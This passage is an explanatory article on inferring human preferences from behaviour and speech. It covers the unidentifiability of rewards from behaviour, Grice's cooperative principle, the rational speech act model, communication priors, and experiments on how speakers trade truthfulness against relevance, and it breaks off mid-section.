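# Truthful and cooperative speaker assumptions in learning human values from language

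## Why behaviour alone does not show what a person wants

A system that acts on people's behalf must learn what they want from what they do or what they say. When it learns from what they say, it may assume that speakers are truthful and cooperative. Roughly, this means that a person who reports a wish means it, is right about it, and has worded it so that the listener can use it. The idea comes from the philosophy of language, and researchers in artificial intelligence and cognitive science have since written it into formulas that estimate preferences from instructions, descriptions and answers.

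Behaviour alone does not show what a person wants, however long we watch, and this is where assumptions about speakers become relevant. Inverse reinforcement learning, the field that Ng and Russell opened in 2000, tries to infer a person's reward function from her behaviour. A reward function gives each outcome or action a number representing how much she wants it. The field rests on the hope that behaviour is a safer guide than what people say, because people can misdescribe themselves more easily than they can fake years of choices.

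### One habit, several explanations

Suppose Ruth ends every working day in a canteen with cake and fruit on the counter, and always takes the cake. Several explanations fit her behaviour. She may like cake best and choose accordingly. She may care more about her health than about cake, but give in every evening. More oddly, she may dislike cake and decide in a way that always leads her to what she dislikes. Or she may have no preference and take whatever is on the left.

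Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave such stories a common form. They call the process that turns a person's wants into behaviour a planner, which may be rational, biased or perverse. Formally, a planner p is a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, a complete list of what the person does in each situation. A planner–reward pair (p, R) explains the person's behaviour if p(R) = π. Ruth the cake lover has a sensible planner and a high reward for cake. Ruth the backslider has a planner that overweights the next five minutes and a reward that ranks fruit above cake. Both pairs return the same policy, but they imply opposite choices for whoever stocks the canteen for her.

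Some of this ambiguity does little harm. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes no choice, so behaviour can't reveal the scale of the rewards, but a learner doesn't need to know it. They also showed that when ambiguity comes from watching a person in too few settings, a learner that can choose the settings needs only a small number of them to resolve it. A subtler ambiguity remains even when the learner knows exactly how the person plans. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a result that goes back to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002: behaviour determines the reward only up to a "potential", an arbitrary function of the person's situation that can be worked into the rewards without changing any choice.

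All of this assumes that the person plans well, or at least in a known way. Ruth, who backslides, does neither, and the learner has no independent record of how she decides.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Without that knowledge, behaviour places no limit on the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy π and every reward function R there is a planner p with p(R) = π, since p can be the planner that returns π whatever the reward. Ruth may want cake, or fruit, or the canteen to close, and for each of these there is a planner that has her take a slice of cake each evening. More data cannot help, because the result holds even when the learner knows her policy perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's point that a description of what is the case does not by itself imply what ought to be.

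If behaviour alone cannot show what a person wants, every course of action risks at least half of the worst possible regret. Regret is the gap between the value that a course of action achieves and the best value available. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which is about a machine whose reward signal may be wrong in any way. The proof pairs each reward function R with its opposite, −R. Let M be the most that any course of action can achieve under R, and m the least. A course of action worth V under R has regret M − V. Under −R it is worth −V and the best available is −m, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. Choosing the R for which M − m is largest gives the bound, because that M − m is the worst possible regret.

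Suppose Ruth wants either cake or fruit in the canteen, and an assistant serves her one of them each evening without knowing which she wants. The dish she wants is worth +1 to her and the other −1. If the assistant always serves cake, it loses nothing if she wants cake and 2 an evening if she wants fruit. If it alternates, it loses 1 an evening on average either way, and no plan guarantees a smaller loss. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence (2022)* has a related theorem. When the true reward could favour either of two states, no plan guarantees more than alternating between them, which loses half of the attainable value.

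The bound describes the worst case and does not measure how often it occurs. It also depends on every reward function remaining possible. Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising for that reason, and conclude from it that researchers should state explicitly how the signal relates to the truth.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Scientists choose among the countless theories that fit the same data by preferring simple ones. The natural reply to the theorem is that a learner with the same preference would reject a planner contrived to return cake from a desire for arson. Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of their paper on this reply. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it (its Kolmogorov complexity), and they give three "degenerate" pairs that are about as simple as any pair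 can be and yet useless. Here, −p is the planner that does with R what p would do with −R.

| Pair | Planner | Reward | What it makes of Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Indifferent: returns π whatever the reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing and eats cake by rote |
| (p_g, R_π) | Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does and never errs |
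| (−p_g, −R_π) | Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants anything except what she does and errs every time |

Any planner-reward pair that explains Ruth also yields her policy once the reward is fed to the planner, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three degenerate pairs needs only the policy plus a line or two of code, so all three lie within a small constant of the minimum complexity. The constant depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the correct pair has the code "0", so the claim is limited to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. Counting running time as well as length makes little difference. Capping the complexity of the planner alone or the reward alone also makes little difference, because one half of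 every degenerate pair is already trivial.

A learner could ban these three by name, but the reversed pair is harder to rule out. If (p, R) explains Ruth, so does (−p, −R), because the two sign changes cancel: −p(−R) = p(R) = π. So the correct account of Ruth, however detailed, has a counterpart that gives her the opposite tastes and weaknesses and predicts the same evenings. The counterpart's only extra code is a double negation. A prior that penalises length might slightly favour one pair, but further observations can't strengthen that preference, since both pairs predict them equally well. If a learner gives the pairs equal weight, R and −R average to zero, so every action has an expected reward of zero.

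Opposite wants can lead to the same action in realistic situations as well as in mathematical examples. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house that loses only if Bob has four tens. Bob has been betting with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have calculated that she will probably win. Or she might want Bob, take his confidence as a sign that he has the four tens, and call so that he can win big. In that hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. A human observer could normally tell them apart by watching other hands, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that such an observer relies on a great many assumptions.

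The proofs show that degenerate pairs are among the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex. They argue that a sensible account of a person must record her biases in detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgements of what counts as irrational differ between cultures and within one person, and that centuries of search have turned up no simple recipe. These are reasons to think the sensible pair is long, but weaker reasons to think it is longer than the shortest program for the person's behaviour. That program may be just as long if the brain really does contain something like wants and a faulty process for pursuing them, in which case the sensible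 pair could be the shortest of all and the degenerate ones slightly longer. This objection does not apply to the reversed pair, which is proved to be nearly the same length as the sensible pair, whichever pair is shortest.

A commenter named Veedrac raised a different doubt, that simplicity may fail to distinguish (p, R) from (−p, −R) as formulas but still distinguish a physical person who competently pursues good things from one who pursues bad things with perfect incompetence. Armstrong (2019) replied in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that "this person has these preferences" is an interpretation people adopt for a purpose, not a further fact about the person. People evolved to interpret each other this way without effort, so it feels like plain observation. One can reject this view of preferences and still accept that a machine lacks the ability until somebody supplies it. Looking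 inside the person's head would not immediately settle the question either. In a later talk, Armstrong drew a diagram of an agent whose whole design is known, erased the labels, and showed that "knowledge" and "preferences" could be swapped.

### Normative assumptions

The learner lacks a normative assumption, which favours one planner–reward pair over others that fit equally well and cannot be derived from observation. Every working method makes one, whether or not its designers say so. Economists who infer preferences directly from purchases assume that buyers are rational. Much of inverse reinforcement learning assumes "noisy rationality", on which people make random mistakes but pick better options more often than worse ones. This excludes the reversed pair, because it rules out planners that aim at the worst option, but it gives the wrong answer for Ruth the backslider. Her lapses are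 regular, so the method counts each one as further evidence that she loves cake. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far a person may depart from each of the standard models of behaviour before the inferred reward goes wrong. They hold that no simple model can fully capture how human preferences relate to behaviour.

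People judge each other's wants and failings every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions that they could not have learned from observation alone. A learner might adopt some of these assumptions. An obvious candidate is that people generally report their wants honestly and helpfully.

Speech is also more practical than demonstration. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling (2018)* observes that it is much easier to say that one wants coffee every morning at 8 than to make it at 8 for several days while a machine watches. But talking is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too. If Ruth says "I wish I ate less cake", her words are compatible with a planner that makes her say the opposite of what she wants. A learner gets more information about her wants from her words only if it assumes some link between what she wants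 and what she says.

### Grice's maxims and the four conditions

The philosopher H. P. Grice gave the classic account of what listeners assume about speakers. *Logic and Conversation* (1975) argues that conversation is usually a joint enterprise, and that people expect each contribution to suit the accepted purpose of the exchange at that point. Grice named this the cooperative principle and listed maxims under four headings. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (Quantity), avoid saying what they believe false or lack adequate evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (Manner). Listeners use these maxims to work out what a speaker meant from what she said. In an example from Davies (2000), one person asks whether there is another pint of milk and the other answers that he is going to the supermarket in five minutes.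 His reply does not literally answer the question, but a listener who assumes he is cooperating can infer that the milk is finished and he will buy some.

Grice compared the maxims to what we expect of someone helping us bake a cake, who should not hand us salt when we need sugar. He thought Quality might deserve a separate status, since the other maxims seem to apply only once it is satisfied. He was less sure why listeners are entitled to expect speakers to follow the maxims. One answer, which he called dull but adequate, is that people do follow them, having learned to as children. He hoped to show that following them is also rational, but admitted that he had not yet done so.

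For learning what people want, it pays to cut the assumption along slightly different lines, into four conditions that can fail separately.

Sincerity means that the speaker says what she believes. Ruth detests walnuts and tells the waiter that she is allergic to them. She is not mistaken about her health or her tastes, she uses words in their usual sense, and she chooses them because they will get the kitchen to serve the cake she wants, so her statement lacks only sincerity. Most lies, unlike hers, also mislead the listener about what to do.

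A speaker is accurate when her beliefs about the world and about her own wants are true. Ruth is wrong about the world if she asks for the carrot cake "because it has no nuts" when it is full of them. She is wrong about her own wants if she sincerely says she would enjoy a week without sugar and then finds it miserable. Grice's maxim of Quality requires only honesty and adequate evidence, so a speaker can satisfy it and still be wrong.

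Informativeness means that the speaker chooses, from the things she could say, one that helps the listener. A friend asks Ruth which of twenty cakes to order for her birthday. Ruth wants lemon but answers, "I like cake." Her answer is honest, correct and clear, but it doesn't help the friend choose.

Speaker and listener have shared meaning when they agree on how words are being used, including when they are not meant literally. Ruth, who is English, asks an American host for biscuits with her tea and gets soft bread rolls, because the two use the word differently. She was sincere, she knew what she wanted, and her request would have been precise to an English listener.

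A speaker is truthful if she is sincere and accurate, so that what she says is so. She is cooperative if she is informative and shares meanings with her listener, which is a narrower sense than Grice's, since he counted truthfulness as part of cooperation. Ruth was truthful but not cooperative on her birthday, and cooperative but not truthful when she invented an allergy. If Ruth looks over the twenty cakes and says "I like the lemon one", a learner that assumes she is truthful can conclude that she likes lemon. It can conclude that she probably likes lemon better than the other nineteen only if she was trying to help it choose, because otherwise her silence about the chocolate cake is not evidence. Grice also noted that a speaker may openly decline to cooperate, for instance by saying that her lips are sealed. A listener who hears that knows to read nothing into what she leaves out, whereas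 a speaker who quietly holds back will mislead him without saying anything false.

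## The rational speech act model of speaker and listener

Grice's maxims make it reasonable for a listener to treat Ruth's silence about the chocolate cake as evidence, but he can't use them to work out how strong that evidence is. He can do so with the three short formulas of the rational speech act (RSA) model. Frank and Goodman introduced the model in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012) as an account of how people understand each other. Researchers have since applied it to metaphor, politeness and vague words, and to estimating what people want from what they say.

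In the rational speech act model, a speaker knows some fact and chooses her words by imagining what a literal-minded listener would conclude from them. The actual listener assumes that she chooses her words this way, and uses this to infer the fact from what she says.

### The three formulas

Write w for a possible state of the world and u for an utterance.

Literal listener: L₀(w | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(w) × P(w)

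Speaker: S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(β × U(u, w)), where U(u, w) = log L₀(w | u) − cost(u)

Pragmatic listener: L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) × P(w)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so we get the probabilities by computing the right-hand side for every option and then scaling the results to add up to one.

The literal listener takes words at their conventional meaning. The lexicon ⟦u⟧(w) is 1 if u is true in state w and 0 if it is false. The prior P(w) is the probability the listener gave to w before Ruth spoke. He rules out every state in which her words would be false and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. Degen's (2023) review, *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, notes that researchers usually treat him as a placeholder and don't claim that such listeners exist. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) explains that the model needs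 him because otherwise the speaker would have to think about a listener who thinks about a speaker, and so on without end.

The speaker chooses from a fixed set of alternative utterances. An utterance's utility is the log of L₀, the probability the literal listener would give to the true state on hearing it, minus a penalty for long or awkward wording. The rationality parameter β (many papers write α) sets how reliably she picks the utterance with the highest utility. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she becomes more likely to pick the best one. When there are no penalties, her probability of choosing an utterance is proportional to L₀ raised to the power β, since exp(β log L₀) = L₀^β.

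The pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule. For each possible state, he multiplies his prior by the probability that Ruth would have said these words if that state were the true one. The state w can also be a fact about Ruth, such as her reward function, and the same calculation then gives a probability to each thing she might want. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) uses the calculation this way, with a speaker who chooses her words to increase the listener's reward rather than to improve his beliefs.

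### "Some of the cookies"

Ruth had three cookies and ate at least one. She tells a colleague, "I ate some of the cookies." He will normally conclude that she left at least one, although "some" is also true if she ate them all. The model here has three states (she ate one, two or three), each with a prior of 1/3. Ruth chooses between "some" and "all", both with zero cost, and β = 1. Degen points out that every state must have at least one true description, so a state in which she ate none would need its own utterance.

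| Cookies eaten | Literal listener after "some" | Literal listener after "all" | Chance that Ruth says "some" | Pragmatic listener after "some" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 4/9 |
| Two | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 4/9 |
| Three | 1/3 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/9 |

"Some" is true in all three states, so the literal listener learns nothing from it, whereas he concludes from "all" that Ruth ate three. If she ate one or two, "all" is false, so she says "some". If she ate three, both words are true, and she weighs each by the probability the literal listener would then give to three. That is 1/3 for "some" and 1 for "all", so she says "some" a quarter of the time. When the pragmatic listener hears "some", he therefore weighs the states 1 : 1 : 1/4, which scales to 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. The probability that she ate all three falls from 1/3 to 1/9 only because she could have said "all" and did not.

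A more reliable speaker strengthens the listener's inference. With β = 2, Ruth says "some" one time in ten when she has eaten everything, and the probability the listener assigns to her having eaten everything after hearing "some" drops to 1/21, about 5%. With β = 4, it is below 1%.

Changing the alternatives can weaken the inference or remove it entirely. Suppose Ruth could also have said "one" or "two", meaning exactly that many. Then "some" is an odd choice whatever she ate. She says it a quarter of the time in every state, so the listener is back at a 1/3 chance that she ate everything. Degen reports a related experimental result, that people find "some" less natural for small sets when number words are available. Adding "some but not all" instead of the number words leaves a 24% chance that she ate everything, because she would often have used the longer phrase if she had left a cookie.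 If the cost of that phrase cuts its weight to a fifth, the chance falls to 14%.

So the listener's conclusion depends on a list of things that Ruth could have said, and RSA includes no theory of what belongs on the list. Degen counts this as a strength, since researchers can test different lists against data. It is less of an advantage for a machine that has to pick one list and act on it.

The listener's prior also affects the interpretation. If the colleague knows that Ruth rarely leaves a cookie, and so gives 80% to three and 10% to each of the others, hearing "some" only lowers his probability for three to 64%. In experiments that Degen reviews, people's expectations affected their reading of "some" less than this calculation predicts. To explain this, she and her co-workers proposed that a surprising remark leads listeners to suspect that the situation is unusual and to set their normal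 expectations aside.

### Where the four conditions sit

The speaker and both listeners share one lexicon of word meanings, so the model cannot represent the case of Ruth and her American host, who mean different things by "biscuits". Extensions of RSA let the listener infer which meanings the speaker has in mind, or whether she is speaking literally.

The speaker is both sincere and accurate because the literal listener gives probability zero to any state in which u is false. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the speaker never says u in such a state. Her formula uses the actual state w, with no separate term for what she believes it to be, so she always knows the truth and the formula cannot represent an honest mistake. Degen links this part of the model to Grice's maxim of Quality, which is less strict. Goodman and Frank describe a variant for speakers with partial knowledge,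 who average over the states they think possible.

Informativeness comes from the term log L₀, and β sets its strength. The cookie example shows its effect separately from that of truthfulness. If Ruth picks "some" or "all" at random, true or not, her words carry no information, and a listener who hears "some" still gives a probability of 1/3 that she ate all three cookies. If she says only true things but β is close to zero, she hardly cares which true thing she says. She then says "some" about half the time when she ate all three, and the listener's probability falls to about 1/5. At β = 1, her preference for informative statements lowers it further, to 1/9.

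The cost term and the prior are not part of any of the four conditions. Cost is close to Grice's maxim of Manner, and the prior is what the listener believes before hearing the utterance.

### How well the model predicts people

Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people recruited online, each of whom saw one set of three objects that differed in two respects, such as colour and shape. In the speaker group, 206 people divided 100 dollars of bets between two words that a speaker might use for a marked object. In the listener group, 263 people read one word, such as "blue", and bet on which object the speaker meant. The remaining 276 read that the speaker had used an unfamiliar word, and also bet on which object the speaker meant. Their bets measured how much each object stood out, and served as the model's prior.

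With β = 1 and equal costs, the speaker formula says to use a true word with a probability inversely proportional to the number of objects it fits. Frank and Goodman found a correlation of 0.98 between this rule and the speakers' bets. The listeners' bets had a correlation of only 0.19 with the prior alone, but 0.99 with the model's combination of prior and speaker. The latter fell to 0.87 when cases in which the model predicted 0 or 100 were excluded.

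That fit is less impressive than it looks. In three similar experiments, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021, *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*) found that RSA did no better than a literal listener model, which uses only word meanings and the prior. They also found that the word fitted only one object in about a third of the original displays, and that in about 40% reasoning could not identify the object. Only about 17% had an answer that a listener could find by reasoning about the speaker.

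Even in those displays, RSA at β = 1 differs little from the literal listener. Suppose a display contains a blue square, a blue circle and a square of another colour, and the speaker says "blue". A speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", so the listener should lean towards the blue square. With equal priors, RSA gives the blue square a probability of 60%, against 50% for the literal listener, which is a small difference for an experiment to detect.

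One set of results that Sikos and colleagues call mixed supports pragmatic listening more than they allow. They reprint a replication by other researchers that used a green circle, a green square and a blue circle, where reasoning about the speaker favours the green circle for both "green" and "circle". People chose it 64% of the time on hearing "green" and 35% on hearing "circle", when most chose the eye-catching blue circle. The green circle stood out least, with 12% of the choices in the salience task. If that task measured the prior correctly, a literal listener would choose the green circle 29% and 17% of the time, and RSA at β = 1 would choose it 38% and 24% of the time, so people favoured it more than the model did in both cases.

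A machine that learns what Ruth wants takes the listener's role, so it depends more on whether human speakers reason this way than on whether human listeners do. Sikos and colleagues agree with the original study that speakers in these games chose informative words, though the games gave them very few words to choose from. Goodman and Frank describe RSA as capturing listeners' "perhaps optimistic" assumptions about speakers. They add that most later work tested listeners, so there is less evidence about speakers.

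Degen credits the framework with explaining why interpretations come in degrees and depend on the purpose of the conversation. For example, "some" suggests "not all" more strongly in answer to "Did Alex eat all of the cookies?" than to "Did Alex eat any?" Her main criticism is that most RSA models cover only a toy domain, with a single exchange and a handful of utterances whose meanings the researcher writes by hand. *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (2022), a survey, also criticizes the fixed list of utterances. Some researchers have partly overcome these limits by combining RSA with neural language models, for instance to caption images and give directions. Degen also observes that exact Bayesian inference becomes intractable for large problems, that human memory and attention are limited, and that people begin speaking before they have planned the sentence, whereas most RSA speakers choose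 among complete sentences.

### The communication prior

RSA usually stops after one speaker and one pragmatic listener. But Ruth might foresee the pragmatic listener's reasoning, and he might foresee that she would. In *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* (2020), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth takes this recursion to its limit. A communication prior is the assumption that a speaker chose her words to communicate. Wentworth wants a machine to treat "I want X" as evidence about what the person wants, instead of taking it completely literally.

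In his example Alice holds a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and may say only "My object is round", "My object is red" or "This is not a pipe". Bob begins with the literal reading. "Round" means the circle, "red" leaves the triangle and the circle equally likely, and "not a pipe" leaves all three. Next he assumes that Alice picked the message that gives her object the highest probability on that reading. With the circle she would have said "round", so "red" means the triangle, and "not a pipe" can only mean the square. Another round of reasoning changes nothing. Each round follows the formula

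Pₖ₊₁(X | "M") ∝ P("M" maximises Pₖ(X | "M") | X) × P₀(X | "M")

where X is the object, "M" the message and P₀ the literal reading. Apart from the treatment of ties, this is RSA with an infinite β, since Alice never settles for second best. Wentworth then replaces the chain with a single condition on where it ends:

P(X | "M") ∝ P("M" maximises P(X | "M") | X) × P₀(X | "M")

Here the same P appears on both sides, so Bob's reading must still hold when Alice chooses her message expecting that reading. Such a reading is a fixed point.

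Whenever the chain settles, it settles on a fixed point, because one more round returns the same answer. But the chain doesn't reach every fixed point, and Wentworth says that the fixed-point condition leaves the reading badly underdetermined. His own example has a second fixed point, in which Bob reads "red" as the circle and "not a pipe" as equally likely to mean the triangle or the square. When Alice has the triangle, she says "not a pipe", because "red" would lead Bob to guess the circle. Neither can do better given what the other does, yet Bob guesses right only two times in three. The chain avoids this outcome because it starts from the literal reading.

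The two versions give the same answer when the literal meanings allow only one solution. In the cookie example, "some" must mean one or two with equal probability, and the chain reaches that answer in one step. The versions differ when the literal meanings don't distinguish between the options. If Alice has two objects and two invented words that fit both equally well, the chain stays at 50 to 50, although either way of pairing words with objects would satisfy the condition. Alice and Bob would need an earlier agreement to choose a pairing. Wentworth makes a similar point about the chain itself, which settles the matter if one of them adopts it and the other knows this.

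With a finite β, the chain may not reach perfect communication. In the cookie example at β = 1, repeated rounds lower the listener's probability that Ruth ate everything from 1/3 to 1/9, 1/21, 1/45 and on towards zero, the fixed-point answer. At β = 1/2, the probability never falls below 1/9. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, prove that the chain maximises a trade-off between being understood and the effort of choosing words precisely. In a simple setting with equally likely meanings, as many words as meanings and no costs, they show that β = 1 is the dividing line above which perfect communication is the best outcome of that trade-off.

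People do not follow the chain of reasoning far. When Zaslavsky and colleagues compared it with choices from an earlier reference game, the fit improved over the first few rounds and then got worse. Goodman and Frank cite a study in which about 15% of participants showed some sign of deeper reasoning. Wentworth accepts this, and would replace the ideal Alice with a rough model of how a person expects her words to be taken. He says his idea solves basically none of the core problems of alignment, but he hopes it will provide a margin of error. A machine whose model of people is close enough could then treat even its own code as a message from its designers and correct the remaining mistakes. He leaves how close the model must be to future work on toy models.

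## Speaker models that infer rewards from instructions and descriptions

In the rational speech act model, a speaker succeeds when the listener assigns high probability to the truth, whatever the listener then does. But when Ruth tells an assistant about cake, she wants to get the right cake. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a friend who is about to step into a busy street. A remark about a passing cloud may reduce his uncertainty about the world as much as a remark about an oncoming car, but only the remark about the car helps him cross.

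These models therefore change the speaker's utility to the reward the listener can expect from what he does after hearing her, and leave the rest of the speaker formula as it was. One version of this speaker picks the best action herself and looks for the words most likely to bring it about, such as "Cross after that car passes!" Another leaves the decision to the listener and values a remark by the average reward of the actions he might take in response. She might say "Look both ways!", which will also help him at the next street.

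When a machine acts on Ruth's behalf, the reward in this formula is hers. The machine can then serve as the pragmatic listener, treating her reward function as the unknown state.

### The mushroom game

Sumers and colleagues worked this out for a guide who advises tourists on picking mushrooms. Each mushroom's reward is the sum of the values of its colour (green +2, red 0, blue −2) and its pattern (spotted +1, solid 0, striped −1), so a green spotted mushroom is worth 3 and a blue striped one −3. The tourist takes one mushroom from a patch of three without knowing these values. The guide knows them and can tell him one thing.

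The speaker can give an instruction, which names one of the nine kinds of mushroom. A literal listener takes that mushroom if the patch has it and otherwise picks at random. The speaker can also give a description, which may be false and assigns one feature a value from −2 to +2, such as "spotted is +1". A literal listener believes it, learns nothing about the other features, and then usually takes the mushroom that looks best to him.

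Three formulas give the value of a remark u. Here w is the list of feature values, s is the patch in front of the tourist, and π(a | u, s) is the probability that he takes mushroom a after hearing u.

Present utility: U_present(u | s, w) = Σₐ π(a | u, s) × R(a, w)

Future utility: U_future(u | w) = Σₛ P(s) × U_present(u | s, w)

Speaker's utility: U(u | w, s, H) = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future

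Present utility is the reward the listener can expect in the patch that both he and the speaker can see. Future utility is the average expected reward over all 84 patches he might encounter. The horizon H is the number of patches in which he will rely on the speaker's remark. At H = 1 the speaker cares only about the visible patch, and that patch matters less to her as H grows.

Suppose the patch contains a red spotted mushroom (worth 1), a red solid one (0) and a blue striped one (−3). With the listener settings that Sumers and colleagues use, the formulas give these values:

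| What the guide says | Present utility (H = 1) | Future utility | H = 2 | H = 4 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the red spotted one" | **1.00** | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| "Spotted is +1" (true) | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| "Spotted is +2" (false) | 0.99 | 0.64 | **0.81** | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| "Blue is −2" (true) | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.73 | **0.84** | 0.91 |
| "Green is +2" (true) | −0.67 | 1.28 | 0.31 | 0.79 | **1.08** |

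The instruction is best if the tourist is visiting only this patch. It is nearly useless in later patches, because two in three have no red spotted mushroom. If he is visiting ten patches, the best remark is a description of green mushrooms, even though this patch has none and he will have to pick at random here. In their simulations, Sumers and colleagues found the same shift from instructions to descriptions as the number of patches grew. They also found that instructions become more useful relative to descriptions as patches get larger, because an instruction can always single out the best mushroom and a description often cannot.

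At H = 2 the best remark is a lie, because the tourist chooses noisily and overstating the value of spots makes him more likely to take the spotted mushroom. In the 2021 simulations, which used the same game with shapes in place of patterns, a speaker who maximised the listener's reward in a single patch told the truth 36% of the time. Her listener earned 1.28 in that patch, against 0.54 for the listener of a speaker who picked true statements at random. Across all patches her listener earned slightly less, 0.52 against 0.54, because he had false beliefs.

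When the speaker considered all nine mushrooms at once, she told the truth more often, 53% of the time, and a speaker with infinite β always did. Sumers and colleagues take this as evidence that considering many future decisions makes a speaker more truthful. But the effect is partly due to the game's scale. The speaker with infinite β always says "green is +2", and she can't exaggerate because +2 is the highest value allowed. In the table, the exaggeration "spotted is +2" scores higher than the true "spotted is +1" at every horizon. Such a speaker is cooperative but has no reason to be sincere unless a falsehood would hurt the listener's later decisions.

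### What ninety-nine guides said

Sumers and colleagues then had people play the guide. They recruited 119 participants on the online platform Prolific, trained them on the game, and kept the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each guide advised 28 tourists. For each tourist, the guide saw one patch and whether the tourist would visit zero, one or three more patches without the guide, which made the horizon 1, 2 or 4. The guide then chose from menus of nine instructions and sixteen descriptions, and never learned how the tourist fared.

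The 99 guides gave 1,203 instructions and 1,569 descriptions. As the model predicts, they favoured instructions at horizon 1 and descriptions at longer horizons. Three guides gave only instructions and three gave only descriptions.

The researchers fed these remarks to several simulated listeners and measured how well each would choose across all 84 patches. The pragmatic listeners work backwards from the remark to the feature values. One of them knows the horizon. Two assume a fixed horizon, and the last infers it together with the values:

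L₁(w | s, u) ∝ Σ_H S₁(u | w, s, H) × P(H) × P(w)

This listener can tell from the type of remark how far ahead the guide was probably thinking. An instruction suggests that she was thinking only of the patch in view, so he should not infer much from it about other mushrooms. A description suggests that she was thinking further ahead.

| Listener | Average future reward | Regret after 25 choices |
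|---|---|---|
| No advice | not applicable | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Picking at random earns 0 on average and always taking the best mushroom earns 1.75, so the best listener earns a little over half of the maximum after a single remark. For the last column, the listeners started from what they had inferred, then tried mushrooms and saw the rewards. Even the literal listener lost much less reward to trial and error because of the advice.

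Oddly, inferring the horizon worked slightly better than knowing it. The gap is only 0.01, though statistically reliable, and Sumers and colleagues attribute it to people not following the theory exactly. A guide who is told that the tourist will visit one patch may still talk as if there were several, and the listener who infers the horizon can pick this up from her words. The researchers chose β = 3 because it worked best on these same remarks, which slightly inflates the pragmatic listeners' scores. This choice can't explain much of their lead, since the listener who infers the horizon scores at least 0.85 for every β from 1 to 10.

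Almost all of the gain came from instructions, on which the pragmatic listener beat the literal one by 0.42 on average. This is because "take the red spotted one" gives a literal listener no information about a patch without one, while a pragmatic listener infers that red and spotted are probably not bad. On descriptions, the pragmatic listener did worse than the literal one by 0.07. A listener who interpreted instructions pragmatically but took descriptions at face value would have earned about 0.97, more than any listener in the experiment.

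The loss on descriptions arises because the model wrongly assumes that guides exaggerate whenever that helps the tourist. Under this assumption, a listener who hears "spotted is +1" considers +2 quite possible. Human guides almost always gave the true value, even when a false one would have earned the tourist more. Sumers and colleagues conclude that their model assumes too little about speakers, and that people's preference for the truth would justify stronger inferences.

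The experiment may overstate that preference. In the attention checks, guides had to describe a given feature and choose between −1 and +1, and the researchers dropped anyone who gave the wrong value in more than one of eight trials. This was a reasonable test of attention, since a wrong value would also have misled the tourist, but it may have suggested to the guides that their task was to report values correctly. The guides also had no personal stake, since the values were part of the game and not their own tastes.

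### Truthfulness against relevance

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, gave the speaker a separate reason to tell the truth. Her utility is now a weighted average:

U(u | w, A) = λ × U_relevance(u | w, A) + (1 − λ) × U_truth(u | w)

A is the set of options in front of the listener. U_relevance is the present utility from the mushroom game, and U_truth is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. At λ = 0 the speaker cares only about saying true things, and at λ = 1 only about the listener's reward. She will say something false if it helps the listener enough, whereas the basic rational speech act speaker never does. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of telling the time. People often round to the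 nearest five minutes, but they give the exact time to someone who is setting a watch.

The 2023 paper tested this in two experiments with mushrooms. In the first, people chose freely among the 30 descriptions. In the second, they saw one description and used a slider to show how inclined they were to say it or stay silent. Some descriptions were true but harmful, such as "spots are +1" when the only spotted mushroom is blue, since the tourist will take it and lose a point. Others were false but useful, such as "red is +1", which steers him away from a blue mushroom.

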